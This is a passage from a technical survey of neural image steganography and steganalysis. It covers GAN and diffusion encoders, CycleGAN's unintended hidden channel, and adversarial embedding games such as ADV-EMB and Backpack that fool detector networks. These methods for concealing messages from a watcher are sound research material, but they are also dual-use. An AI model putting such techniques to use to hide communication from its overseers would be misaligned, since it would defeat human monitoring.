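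Retraining also makes more work for the sender, who has to share the new networks with the receiver. If the two trained separately, even on the same images, their codes might be incompatible. Hayes and Danezis say their networks take up about 70 megabytes, and they assume that the watcher doesn't see the transfer.

A cover from an unfamiliar source can also confuse a detector. *Steganographic Generative Adversarial Networks* (Volkhonskiy, Nazarov and colleagues, 2017) describes SGAN, in which a network generates the covers and a simple fixed algorithm hides the message by adding or subtracting 1 at selected pixel values. The generator trains against two discriminators. One separates real images from generated ones, and the other separates generated covers from the same covers with a message inside. The first discriminator needed more than 70% of the weight in the loss, because otherwise the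 pictures looked like noise.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues trained a separate detector on photographs of faces, where it reached 96.2% accuracy. On SGAN's images it reached only 50.1%. However, it did almost as badly, at 52.2%, on images from an ordinary GAN not trained against a hidden-message detector. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the switch from photographs to synthetic images.

When trained on the ordinary GAN's images instead, the detector reached 98.2% accuracy on images from the same random seed (the number that starts the random generation) and 51.7% on images from another. Some of the 98.2% may reflect memorization, if the same seed produced the same pictures again. Training on images from several seeds raised accuracy on a new seed to 64.9%. Chaumont notes that the SGAN paper contains many errors and that a conference rejected it. He also thinks a sender would do better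 to pick a suitably noisy photograph than to generate a cover image.

### Learning where to change pixels

In another group of designs, the encoder network only learns where changes are least conspicuous. A conventional algorithm then hides the message there, so the receiver needs no neural network. The first of these designs was ASDL-GAN in 2017. Yang, Liu and colleagues followed it with UT-GAN in *Spatial Image Steganography Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (2018).

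Both systems train in the same sequence of steps:

1. The encoder network assigns every pixel of a cover a probability of changing.
2. A random draw for each pixel turns those probabilities into changes of −1, 0 or +1.
3. Adding the changes to the cover gives a simulated stego image.
4. The detector learns to separate covers from these images, and the encoder's probabilities shift towards changes that the detector misses.

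The encoder's loss also includes a term that keeps the payload at its target, because otherwise the encoder would do best by changing nothing. A pixel with a 10% chance of changing, split evenly between up and down, can carry at most about 0.57 bits, and the total over all pixels has to match the target payload.

The random draw in the second step is hard to train through because its result jumps from one whole number to another, so a tiny shift in a probability usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. ASDL-GAN uses an additional small network, trained to imitate the draw. Yang and colleagues instead used a smooth formula that rises almost as steeply as the jump but still has a usable gradient.

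To measure security they trained new detectors on each method's output, using SRM, a large set of hand-designed statistics about neighbouring pixels. These were the values of P_e on BOSS images of 512 by 512 pixels:

| Payload (bits per pixel) | UT-GAN | ASDL-GAN | S-UNIWARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22.4% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| 0.2 | 33.0% | not tested | 31.9% |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 33.0% | 40.4% |

UT-GAN beat a method designed by an expert when both were tested against newly trained detectors, but by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The encoders of Hayes and Danezis, Shi and Zhang, and Zhu and colleagues had not done this. Much of the improvement since ASDL-GAN came from changes people made to the design. In a test on smaller images, the detector's error rate (P_e) against UT-GAN was 26.6%. It fell to 20.3% when Yang and colleagues put ASDL-GAN's encoder network back in, and to 23.1% when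 they restored the older way of imitating the random draw.

They also tested a detector that uses information about which pixels an encoder is likely to change. At 0.4 bits per pixel, it reduced UT-GAN's P_e to 18.2%. When they gave the co-trained detector the same kind of information and trained the encoder against it, P_e rose to 20.4%. This reversed about half of the drop, but at 0.1 bits per pixel the gain was only a quarter of a percentage point.

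Assessments of UT-GAN differ. Chaumont rates a later version about level with HILL, one of the strongest expert methods of the time, while *GIFDL* (2025) says it resists detection better than HILL. *GIFDL* also describes a weakness in both UT-GAN and ASDL-GAN, which each trained against a single, fairly weak detector.

### A hidden channel that nobody asked for

These projects were all designed to hide messages, but *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports hidden information in a system designed to translate pictures. CycleGAN has two generators. For example, one might turn aerial photographs into street maps while the other turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results resemble genuine maps and photographs. A *cycle consistency* loss also compares each photograph with the version produced by translating it into a map and back.

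Chu and colleagues trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One test photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in their exact places in the reconstructed photograph. When the researchers amplified the map's local contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern even in areas that had looked blank.

A map has far less detail than a photograph, and many photographs fit the same map. A map with no hidden data doesn't contain enough information to restore the dots, so the first generator could satisfy the cycle loss only by storing the missing detail somewhere. It hid the detail in slight variations in shade, which kept both that loss and the discriminator's loss low. The second generator learned to decode these variations, and as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough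 to make that generator produce a chosen photograph.

The losses resemble those of Hayes and Danezis: one rewards the recovery of information and the other rewards an ordinary appearance. Together they produced a hidden channel, although the networks were given no message, key or instruction to hide anything. The map discriminator failed to prevent this, even though standard contrast enhancement made the signal visible. Chu and colleagues did not train a new detector on the maps, but one would probably have detected the signal easily.

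The channel was also fragile. JPEG compression or random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to ruin the reconstruction. Later designers used CycleGAN to hide information on purpose, according to *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), but for most users the hidden signal is a nuisance. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) proposes a filter for microscopy, where researchers use CycleGAN to turn outlines of cell nuclei into realistic images for training other software. The filter removes the finest detail from each generated image before it reaches the second generator. Software trained on the filtered system's images was better at finding nuclei in two public datasets.

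## The learned encoders retested with fresh detectors

Yedroudj and colleagues built Yedroudj-Net, one of the best detectors available in 2018. They judged the encoders of Hayes and Danezis and of Zhu and colleagues "very detectable" by a watcher who knows the method.

Yedroudj and colleagues list other faults besides the lack of a separate key for each image. The encoders use decimal pixel values, and when the team rounded them, the receivers no longer extracted the messages correctly. Both encoders also trained on tiny pictures, one on 32 by 32 pixels and the other on 16 by 16. A sender could split a larger photograph into tiles of that size, but the joins between the tiles might leave traces.

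The remaining criticism is of ATS, the detector both teams used. ATS is meant for a watcher whose covers differ from the sender's, and it assumes that embedding always shifts an image's statistics in the same direction, which may not be true of a learned encoder. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it does little to defend the encoders, since ATS had already detected HiDDeN easily when it could run the encoder.

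### Three new encoders

Yedroudj and colleagues built a stand-in for the two earlier systems, based on the same principle, and then improved it twice. They did not measure P_e for the earlier systems themselves. The stand-in uses a key to scatter the message bits over a grid the size of the image, and convolutional layers merge the grid with the cover. It sets no limit on how much a pixel can change.

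The next version can change a pixel only by −1, 0 or +1, and a setting called β controls how many pixels it changes. The final version keeps that limit and adds a network that estimates the original cover from the stego image. The receiver subtracts this estimate from the stego image to isolate the changes.

All three encoders trained against a copy of Yedroudj-Net pretrained on 4,000 pairs of covers and S-UNIWARD images. Yedroudj and colleagues then froze each encoder, used it to hide messages in 10,000 photographs from a collection it had not trained on, and trained a new Yedroudj-Net on the resulting images.

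| Encoder | Bits sent per pixel | Bits the receiver gets wrong | P_e of a fresh Yedroudj-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the earlier systems | 0.4 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Changes limited to ±1 | 0.4 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Changes limited to ±1, with cover estimate | 0.4 | 6% | 10.8% |
| WOW (hand-designed) | 0.3 | 0% | 22.4% |
| S-UNIWARD (hand-designed) | 0.3 | 0% | 27.3% |

The hand-designed methods are tested at 0.3 bits per pixel because the learned encoders need error correction, which uses part of the payload. For the best learned encoder, Yedroudj and colleagues propose a code that sends 11 message bits in every group of 15 and can repair one wrong bit per group, which leaves 0.29 bits per pixel. However, if 6% of bits go wrong at random, about 23% of groups will contain two or more errors, and no code could carry more than about 0.27 bits per pixel at that error rate. The real payload is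 therefore probably a little lower than they state, so the learned encoder compares slightly worse with S-UNIWARD.

Shorter messages didn't help much either. The stand-in's P_e was 3.7% at 0.2 bits per pixel and 2.5% at 1 bit per pixel. When the best encoder sent about a third of its usual message, P_e rose only from 10.8% to 11.1%, because the encoder had learned to make a certain amount of change and still made that much for the shorter message.

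Yedroudj and colleagues also trained a second, deeper detector, CovPool-Net, on the output of the two improved encoders. Its P_e was 10.2% for one and 11.3% for the other, almost the same as Yedroudj-Net's. They conclude that the encoder had not merely learned to exploit weaknesses of the design it trained against. The result supports this, because CovPool-Net should otherwise have done clearly better. But both detectors were fresh, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the co-trained copy was than a fresh one.

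### Why a co-trained detector can stay at chance

In Hayes and Danezis's experiment, the co-trained detector did no better than guessing, but a new copy of the same network could tell covers from stego images. A detector can score 50%, the score expected from guessing, either because the two kinds of image match or because it hasn't learned the difference.

Suppose an encoder can leave its traces in either the light or the dark parts of a picture. The detector learns to check the dark parts, so the encoder moves its traces to the light parts. The detector learns to check those but stops catching traces in the dark parts, so the encoder moves them back. Over many rounds the detector may be right only half the time, although anyone who froze the encoder at any point could train a new detector to catch it.

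This could happen because the detector is too small to check both the light and dark parts, or because it gets too few updates to catch up before the encoder switches again. It might also forget the earlier trick because it trains only on the encoder's latest output. If it could learn to check the light parts without forgetting the dark ones, the encoder could no longer evade it by switching between them.

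Detector size can't fully explain Hayes and Danezis's result, since the fresh copy was no larger. Size may have mattered more for HiDDeN's small detector, but Zhu and colleagues' tests can't show whether it did, because they used ATS rather than a fresh copy.

The number of updates is harder to assess. Yedroudj and colleagues updated their detector once for every 50 updates of the encoder and receiver, far short of the full training that Goodfellow and colleagues' proof assumes. Training the detector somewhat more often than the encoder may not be enough either, since Abadi and Andersen's eavesdropper trained twice as often as the sender and still did worse than versions of it retrained against a frozen sender. But the retrained versions got more updates and also faced a sender that no longer changed, so these results can't distinguish slow learning from forgetting. Yedroudj and colleagues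 varied neither the size of their detector nor its share of the updates. Mixing images from earlier encoders into the detector's training, with everything else unchanged, would be one way to test for forgetting.

Another possible cause is the loss. In Yedroudj and colleagues' system, the encoder's loss gives a weight of 0.2 to changes in the picture, 0.4 to the receiver's errors and 0.4 to fooling the detector. Training can settle where these three terms balance, and covers and stego images may still differ there because removing the remaining difference would lose too many message bits. The ideal game of Goodfellow and colleagues has no message to preserve, so its generator can match the distribution of real data exactly.

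Their experiments with β show this trade-off. As they lowered β from 0.4 to 0 in the encoder limited to ±1, the fresh detector's P_e rose from 6% to 30%, but the receiver's bit error rate rose from 5% to 40%. With 40% random errors, even a perfect error-correcting code would cut the payload from 0.4 to about 0.01 bits per pixel. The trade-off explains why training can end with a detectable encoder, but it doesn't fully explain why the co-trained detector misses the remaining traces. A detector that gives every image a probability of one half also passes back almost no gradient, so training does little to improve the encoder further.

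### Newer encoders that alter a cover

Most newer designs hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. Many use an *invertible network*, in which every step can run backwards, so the same weights can both hide and recover the picture. The payload can reach 24 bits per pixel, 60 times the 0.4 used in most of the tests above, although the recovered picture need not be exact.

In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight detectors separately on the output of twelve learned encoders, seven that hide pictures and five that hide text. The table gives P_e for two of the detectors on ALASKA#2, a varied collection of photographs made for testing steganalysis.

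| Encoder | Hidden content | P_e of SiaStegNet | P_e of SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN (2018) | Text | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| SteganoGAN (2019) | Text | 11.9% | 49.7% |
| HiNet (2021) | Picture | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepMIH (2023) | Picture | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| StegFormer (2024) | Picture | 0.4% | 49.1% |
| CLPSTNet (2025) | Text | 1.9% | 49.5% |

Yedroudj and colleagues' verdict still holds for these encoders. SiaStegNet's P_e was below 2% on eleven of the twelve. On SteganoGAN, which also trained against a detector, it was 11.9%, still far below what guessing would give. SiaStegNet detected nearly all the images from HiDDeN, which Yedroudj and colleagues had judged only through a stand-in. HiDDeN's receiver did not recover a single text exactly, perhaps because HiDDeN was designed for much shorter messages.

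A freshly trained detector can perform no better than chance even when the images contain plenty of detectable traces. SRNet did so on DeepMIH's images, while SiaStegNet made one error in a thousand. SRNet probably had too little training data. Chaumont notes that it learns its own image filters instead of starting with fixed ones, and therefore needs more than 15,000 pairs of images and careful initialisation. Sun and colleagues trained on about 5,000 photographs from ALASKA#2. If they had tested only with SRNet, four of the six encoders in the table would have looked almost perfectly secure.

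Weak tests like these may explain some of the favourable results in papers that introduce new encoders. *FIIH* (2024), which presents an invertible design, cites earlier findings that traditional statistical methods do no better than chance against such networks. In its own test, SRNet got better at detection as the training set grew.

Mallet and Bas (2026) used traditional methods in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* and got a very different result. They trained a support vector machine on SRM's hand-designed statistics, using images from five encoders. Its accuracy was above 99% for HiNet, PRIS, DeepMIH and an encoder by Weng and colleagues. It was 80% for an early system by Shumeet Baluja, who had said that he was not trying to conceal the existence of a message.

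They also built a much simpler detector. It splits an image into bands of coarse and fine detail, separates the weaker signals in those bands into two components, and describes each component with four numbers, such as its average and spread. With only these eight numbers per image, the detector was right 80% to 85% of the time on the three invertible designs. The separation works because these encoders add a recognisable version of the hidden picture to the cover, whereas a good method would leave something closer to random noise.

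The two 2026 studies disagree about DeepMIH. Sun and colleagues also tried a detector based on SRM, which reached only 52% accuracy, while Mallet and Bas report 99.9%. The gap could come from the studies' different photographs, their different classifiers, or their different versions of DeepMIH, since Mallet and Bas used the published one and Sun and colleagues trained their own. The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on hand-designed statistics, but in both studies at least one fresh detector caught DeepMIH almost every time.

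Nearly all of these results depend on having the right training examples. When Sun and colleagues trained a detector called StegNet on StegFormer's images, it detected those very well but missed about 99% of the images from an encoder based on Baluja's design. Changing the cover images could hurt detection just as much. When trained and tested on ALASKA#2 covers, StegNet recognised that same encoder's images with 98.6% accuracy, but it missed nearly all of the encoder's images when the covers came from DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs.

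In *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness and partly overcame it. They trained six standard detectors on faces altered by a modified HiNet, then tested them on everyday photographs altered by other encoders. All six performed at chance against StegFormer.

Their alternative is a network trained to hide pictures, recover them, and return ordinary covers unchanged. Given a suspicious image, the network tries to extract a hidden picture and labels the image as stego if the result differs too much from the input. On the same everyday photographs, accuracy was between 81% and 91%, depending on the encoder. It was 98% or higher on DIV2K, but Wang and colleagues had used DIV2K to choose the threshold, so those scores may overstate the network's accuracy.

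When a design has no key, a watcher may be able to see the hidden picture as well as detect it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, trained a HiNet receiver in the usual way and used it on images from ten other encoders that had played no part in its training. It often recovered a blurred but recognisable version of the hidden picture. To measure this, they had an image-recognition model search a gallery for the original. The top match was correct for 65% of the pictures hidden by one encoder, Ectformer, but for less than 1% of those hidden by StegFormer. Adjusting the receiver's training raised StegFormer's figure to 14%. Encoders trained separately evidently hide pictures in similar ways.

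### Images generated around a message

A *diffusion model* creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Some recent methods put the message into the starting noise, so they never alter a finished cover. The receiver runs the model backwards to estimate that noise and reads the message from it.

A detector for a diffusion-based encoder should compare pictures that carry messages with pictures from the same model that don't. Sun and colleagues instead compared images from CRoSS, one such encoder, with photographs. The detector SiaStegNet made no errors (P_e = 0), but it could have achieved this by recognising that the pictures were synthetic. For its covers, *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) used ordinary images from the same diffusion model. In that test, detectors caught HiNet more easily than they caught methods that generate the stego image directly.

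But a watcher can also run the model backwards. In *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) did this to a method that earlier tests on the finished images had failed to detect. The starting noise is a list of 16,384 numbers, normally drawn from a bell curve. The method replaces them with a 16,384-bit message, writing each bit as +1 or −1, and then mixes the numbers using a secret key.

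The mixing hides the individual bits but preserves the list's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. With a message, the length is always exactly 128 (√16,384). Ordinary noise has nearly the same average length, but the length varies slightly from picture to picture, with a variance of 0.5.

Running the model backwards introduces errors that almost hide this difference. The measured variance was 5.50 for ordinary pictures and 4.91 for those with messages. A test based on the variance had a P_e of 48.4% on a single image, barely better than guessing. P_e fell to 45.0% on batches of 10 images and 34.0% on batches of 100, as one would expect from a small leak that adds up as more images are sent. When the model used 50 steps instead of 20, the backward run was more accurate and P_e for a batch of 100 fell to 30.0%.

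Levecque and colleagues also found a simple remedy, in which the sender draws a random length from the normal distribution of lengths and rescales the noise to match. Their test then had a P_e of about 50% at every batch size, and the receiver read the message as accurately as before. The 50% P_e shows only that this particular test no longer works.

Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, aim for a stronger guarantee. They show that an earlier method with realistic output is almost always detectable once the watcher recovers the starting noise. Their own method leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged. They prove that no efficient watcher can tell the pictures it produces from the model's ordinary output, even one that has the model, the prompt and every setting except the key. As with Hopper and colleagues'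 theorem, the proof relies on standard cryptography.

The conclusion about learned encoders therefore doesn't apply to these methods, but co-training played no part in their success. People wrote the rules that turn a message into noise, and the diffusion model was trained to make pictures without a hidden-message detector. The model is the sampler that Hopper and colleagues' proof required.

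## Attack and retraining in rounds, 2018 to 2021

Learned encoders that write the message themselves mostly did worse than hand-designed methods against newly trained detectors. From 2018, other researchers kept a hand-designed method for writing the message and used a detector's gradients only to choose which changes to make. The receiver needs no retraining with this approach, so a sender who obtains a copy of a new detector can respond to it immediately.

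### Embedding costs and syndrome coding

Like MOD and ASO, these methods first give each pixel, or each frequency coefficient of a JPEG file, an embedding cost. *Syndrome coding* then finds a set of changes that carries the message at a low total cost. In a small example, three cover bits a, b and c carry two message bits. The first message bit is 0 if a and b are equal and 1 if they differ, and the second compares b with c in the same way. If only the first comparison gives the wrong result, the sender can flip a, or flip both b and c. If a is in clear sky and b and c are in foliage, flipping b and c may have the lower total cost. The receiver makes the same two comparisons whichever bits were flipped, and doesn't need to know the costs. Practical codes do this across a whole image, usually with a total cost within 5% to 7% of the lowest possible, according to *Optimizing Additive Approximations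 of Non-Additive Distortion Functions* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2021).

In experiments, researchers usually skip the coding and draw the changes at random, with the probabilities that ideal coding would produce. A coefficient can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, and

probability of an option = e^(−λ × its cost) / (sum of e^(−λ × cost) over the three options)

Leaving the coefficient unchanged normally has an embedding cost of zero. The experimenter sets a single λ for the whole image so that the changes carry exactly as many bits as the message contains.

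### An attack on one detector

Tang and colleagues started from the costs of J-UNIWARD and attacked XuNet, the 20-layer network whose P_e against J-UNIWARD was 18.1%. They called the attack AMA in 2018 and ADV-EMB in the journal version, *CNN-Based Adversarial Embedding for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2019). It treats each image separately:

1. The encoder hides the whole message at J-UNIWARD's costs. If the detector passes the image, the encoder stops there.
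2. Otherwise it starts again and sets aside 10% of the coefficients as *adjustable*. The other 90%, the *common* coefficients, carry 90% of the message at the usual costs.
3. It computes the detector's gradient on this half-finished image, using the false label "cover". For each adjustable coefficient, it halves the cost of the change that lowers the loss and doubles the cost of the opposite change.
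4. It hides the rest of the message in the adjustable coefficients at the new costs and runs the detector on the finished image.
5. If the detector still flags the image, the encoder tries again with 20% adjustable, then 30%, and so on. If even 100% fails, it outputs the ordinary J-UNIWARD image.

Suppose λ × cost is 2 in both directions for some coefficient. The coefficient then has a 10.7% chance of going up and the same chance of going down. If λ stays the same, the adjustment changes the product to 1 in the favoured direction and 4 in the other, and the chances become 26.5% and 1.3%. The favoured direction is now 20 times as likely, but the code can still use the other when the message requires it.

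The encoder searches for the smallest adjustable share for two reasons. First, lopsided changes carry less information, so the encoder has to change more coefficients to fit the message in. A coefficient that changes a tenth of the time can carry 0.57 bits if both directions are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if it always moves the same way. Second, Tang and colleagues expected that an image tailored too closely to one detector would be easier for others to recognise.

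Most images needed little or no adjustment to evade the detector. At 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, it already missed 19% of the ordinary J-UNIWARD images, and an adjustable share of 10% or 20% was enough for another 58%. The attack failed on 0.4%. It raised the proportion of non-zero coefficients that changed from 8.80% to 8.95%.

### What survives one retraining

Tang and colleagues used 500,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. They trained the target detector on 250,000 and a fresh detector on another 150,000, then tested both on the remaining 100,000. The attack raised the target's miss rate from 18.7% to 99.6% and its P_e to 58.5%. The fresh detector, trained on the attacked images, had a P_e of 25.8%.

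That is still higher than the 18.7% for plain J-UNIWARD against its own fresh detector. J-UNIWARD reaches a similar figure, 25.3%, only at a lower payload of 0.3 bits per coefficient. At equal risk, the attack therefore allows about 0.1 bits more per coefficient, or a message a third longer. The margin was about the same at other payloads. For example, the attacked images had a P_e of 33.6% at 0.3 bits, and J-UNIWARD had 34.0% at 0.2 bits.

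The gain was smaller against other kinds of detectors. GFR and DCTR are two large sets of hand-designed statistics for JPEG images. With fresh training, GFR's P_e was 34.2% on attacked images and 30.4% on ordinary ones, and DCTR's was 37.9% and 36.3%. On a second collection, made from the BOSS photographs, GFR detected the attacked images better than the freshly trained XuNet did, with a P_e of 24.9% against 26.4%. XuNet was better on plain J-UNIWARD, at 19.5%. A watcher who picked the better detector each time would therefore limit the encoder's gain to 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 using XuNet alone.

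### Five rounds

Tang and colleagues then repeated the exchange. In each later round, the encoder attacked a detector trained on the previous round's stego images, and the watcher trained a new detector on the new images. The payload stayed at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient.

| Round | P_e of the stale detector | P_e of the fresh detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 26.3% |
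| 3 | 62.3% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 23.2% |

In every round, the stale detector missed at least 97% of the stego images, while a fresh detector caught about three quarters of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that whoever moves last, knowing what the other side has done, has a great advantage.

Moving last helps the encoder more than the detector. An encoder that moves last makes the detector useless, but even when the detector moves last, the encoder still does better than J-UNIWARD. That lead shrank from 7.1 percentage points in round one to 4.5 in round five. With 100,000 test images of each kind, sampling error is only about 0.1 points, so the fresh detector did improve. However, Tang and colleagues ran the game only once, so luck in training could explain part of the decline.

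Outside the laboratory, which side moves last depends on when the watcher has to decide. A filter that must pass or block an image on arrival is always a stale detector if the sender has a copy of it. But a sender can't revise an image after sending it, and a watcher who stores the images can retrain and check them again. A watcher with the same target detector can also reproduce ADV-EMB exactly to make training examples, because the search follows a fixed rule. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a game in which the adjustable share can be chosen freely.

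In the 2018 game, each target detector had trained on the stego images of only one earlier round. For the journal version, Tang and colleagues ran three rounds and trained the target on ordinary J-UNIWARD images plus the stego images from every earlier round. The fresh detector's P_e in round three was 27.8%, compared with 25.3% in the first version. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that the encoder improves more when its target has trained on more of the earlier rounds.

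The same fresh detector had a P_e of 26.9% on images from round one and 30.6% on those from round two, though it had trained on neither. The encoder was evidently not hiding messages in a new way each round. Tang and colleagues think the attack makes broadly similar changes every time, so a detector that has learned to spot them in one round can mostly spot them in another.

### Why a stronger attack leaves more traces

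In another experiment, Tang and colleagues switched off the search and used the same adjustable share for every image.

| Adjustable share | P_e of the stale detector | P_e of the fresh detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every image | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| 30% in every image | 52.3% | 22.8% |
| 50% in every image | 56.9% | 18.7% |
| Smallest share that works | 58.5% | 25.8% |

As the fixed share grows, the old detector gets worse and a detector trained on the new images gets better. At 50%, the attack fools the old detector almost every time, but the new one detects the images as easily as those made with plain J-UNIWARD. The gradient points towards whatever one particular network misclassifies as a cover. When half the coefficients are biased in that direction, the bias is a regularity that ordinary photographs lack, and a network trained on the new images can learn it.

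A small fixed share of 10%, by contrast, leaves many images with enough of J-UNIWARD's usual traces for either detector to catch them. The search does better than any fixed share because it leaves some images alone and uses a larger share on others. Its share averages about 17%.

Tang and colleagues also tried reversing the gradient's directions, which left the costs just as lopsided but in the wrong directions. The fresh detector's P_e was then 19.3%, close to the baseline, so the gain comes from the gradient's directions and not from the lopsidedness itself. Part of the gain seems to be a real improvement in the images. By GFR's statistics, the attacked images were about a fifth closer to covers than J-UNIWARD's, even though the attack changed more coefficients.

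The key also matters. When the share was fixed at 30% and the adjustable coefficients were in the same positions in every image, the fresh detector's P_e fell from 22.8% to 14.6%, well below the baseline, even though the detector was not given those positions. When the search was on, reusing the positions made little difference, probably because the share varied from image to image.

### Keeping every detector

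An encoder that answers only the newest detector can return to a trick that an older one would have caught, like the encoder that keeps moving its traces between the light and dark parts of a picture. Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, prevented this by keeping all the detectors. Their *min-max* scheme starts with one detector trained on ordinary stego images and then repeats two steps:

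1. For each cover, the encoder looks for the stego image that does best against the whole set of detectors. It judges an image by the highest suspicion score that any of them gives it, and picks the image for which this highest score is lowest.
2. A new detector trains on the chosen images and joins the set.

Suppose two detectors give suspicion scores to two candidate images. The first image scores 0.1 and 0.8, and the second scores 0.40 and 0.45. An encoder that used only the first detector's scores would choose the first image. The min-max encoder chooses the second, because its worst score is 0.45, compared with 0.8 for the first.

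The sender can run all of this in private before sending anything. Bernard and colleagues measure P_e by training one more detector on the final images, so the real watcher still trains last. In the 2019 experiments, the scheme raised P_e from 7% to 20% for a newly trained XuNet and from 10% to 23% for GFR, which the encoder had not targeted. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (2020) reports similar figures for JPEG quality 75, where P_e rose from 7.1% to 20.7% in eight rounds. At quality 95, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% in three rounds.

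These experiments used ADV-EMB to make the stego images, which limited the results. ADV-EMB computes the gradient only once, from whichever detector currently rates the image most likely to be stego, without using the others. Bernard and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2021. In *Backpack* (2022), Bernard, Bas and colleagues tested the images against each detector and found that they generally fooled only the newest one. The older detectors could still recognise them, even though the encoder kept those detectors in its set.

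### Backpack

Bernard and colleagues replaced ADV-EMB with Backpack, an attack that adjusts all the costs in many small steps. Each step finds the detector that currently gives the highest score and moves the costs in the direction that lowers that score. The targeted detector can change from one step to the next.

To do this, Backpack needs the gradient of a detector's score with respect to the costs. Two operations get in the way. One is the random draw that turns probabilities into whole-number changes, the same obstacle that ASDL-GAN and UT-GAN faced. Backpack adds a random number g to the logarithm of each option's probability. If g comes from a suitable distribution, the Gumbel distribution, then picking the option with the largest total reproduces the right probabilities exactly. Backpack replaces this pick with a weighted average of −1, 0 and +1, in which each option has

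weight proportional to e^((g + ln probability) / τ)

Weights of 5%, 15% and 80% on changes of −1, 0 and +1 give an average change of +0.75. As the *temperature* τ falls, the largest weight approaches 100% and the average approaches +1. The average varies smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a usable gradient. Backpack starts with a high temperature and lowers it when the smoothed images fool every detector while at least one detector still catches the real, whole-number images.

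The other obstacle is keeping the payload fixed. Whenever a cost changes, λ has to change as well to keep the message at full length, but no formula gives λ directly. The gradient of λ can still be worked out from the condition that the total information, H, stays constant:

change in λ per unit of cost = −(change in H per unit of cost) / (change in H per unit of λ)

Backpack includes this correction in every step. It stops when the real stego images score no higher than their cover on any detector in the set, or when it reaches a step limit.

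Bernard and colleagues ran seven rounds on 512-by-512-pixel photographs at quality 75, with 0.4 bits hidden per non-zero coefficient. The encoder's set contained only XuNet detectors. The table gives P_e for four kinds of fresh detector.

| Encoder | XuNet (targeted) | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Min-max with ADV-EMB | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
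| Min-max with Backpack | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

XuNet's P_e was 9.7% after one round of Backpack, 16.8% after two and 47.6% after seven, when a newly trained XuNet was barely better than guessing. XuNet's result alone overstates the encoder's success, because SRNet, trained on the same images, still had a P_e of only 15.6%. The images contained plenty of traces that XuNet couldn't learn. Against a watcher who uses the best of the four detectors, seven rounds raised P_e from 6.0% to 15.6%, which is a large gain for the encoder but still far from undetectable.

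Even 15.6% may overstate how well the encoder evades detection, because the fresh detectors trained on only 4,000 covers and 4,000 stego images. Detectors in Tang and colleagues' experiments trained on 150,000 of each, and SRNet in particular benefits from more data.

Bernard and colleagues also let the encoder target three network designs at once, XuNet, SRNet and EfficientNet, so each round added three detectors. By the third round, optimising a single image took 16 minutes on average on a data-centre processor. From the fourth round, the processor's memory could no longer hold all the detectors, so the encoder targeted only the nine newest. The resulting embedding costs were specific to their payload. They made images harder to detect than J-UNIWARD's at 0.3 bits per coefficient and above, but easier to detect at 0.1 and 0.2 bits. The costs also didn't carry over from one source of photographs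 to another, which Bernard and colleagues attribute to the detectors' own failure to carry over.

J-UNIWARD is equally likely to raise or lower a coefficient, and on average its changes to different coefficients are uncorrelated. Backpack's optimised changes are weakly correlated, both within the eight-by-eight blocks that make up a JPEG image and between neighbouring blocks, although nobody programmed this pattern. Bernard and colleagues suspect that the correlations cancel artefacts that embedding would otherwise leave at the edges of blocks. Designers had earlier coordinated neighbouring changes by hand for similar reasons, so optimisation seems to have produced a new form of a known idea.

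### A detector that looks somewhere else

At JPEG quality 100, the setting used for 16% of images uploaded to Flickr, a watcher can also detect hidden data from rounding errors. Decompressing a JPEG produces decimal brightness values, which software rounds to whole numbers. The rounding errors in covers have a characteristic spread, and hidden data disturbs it. A version of XuNet that examined only these errors misjudged 3 of 5,000 J-UNIWARD stego images at 0.1 bits per coefficient and none of the covers.

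In 2021, Bernard and colleagues had reported much better figures for the encoder at quality 100. After eight rounds with Backpack, at four times the payload, P_e was 37.4% for XuNet and 25.3% for SRNet. None of the detectors in that test examined rounding errors directly, and the encoder had been trained only to evade detectors that analyzed the image itself.

An encoder can also learn to evade the rounding detector, but only at a much lower payload. Bernard and colleagues found 0.1 bits too difficult and reduced the payload to 0.01 bits. At that payload, the detector's P_e rose from 6.0% to 36.4% after four rounds. P_e also rose for rounding detectors of other designs, which the encoder had not targeted.

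### Learning costs by reward

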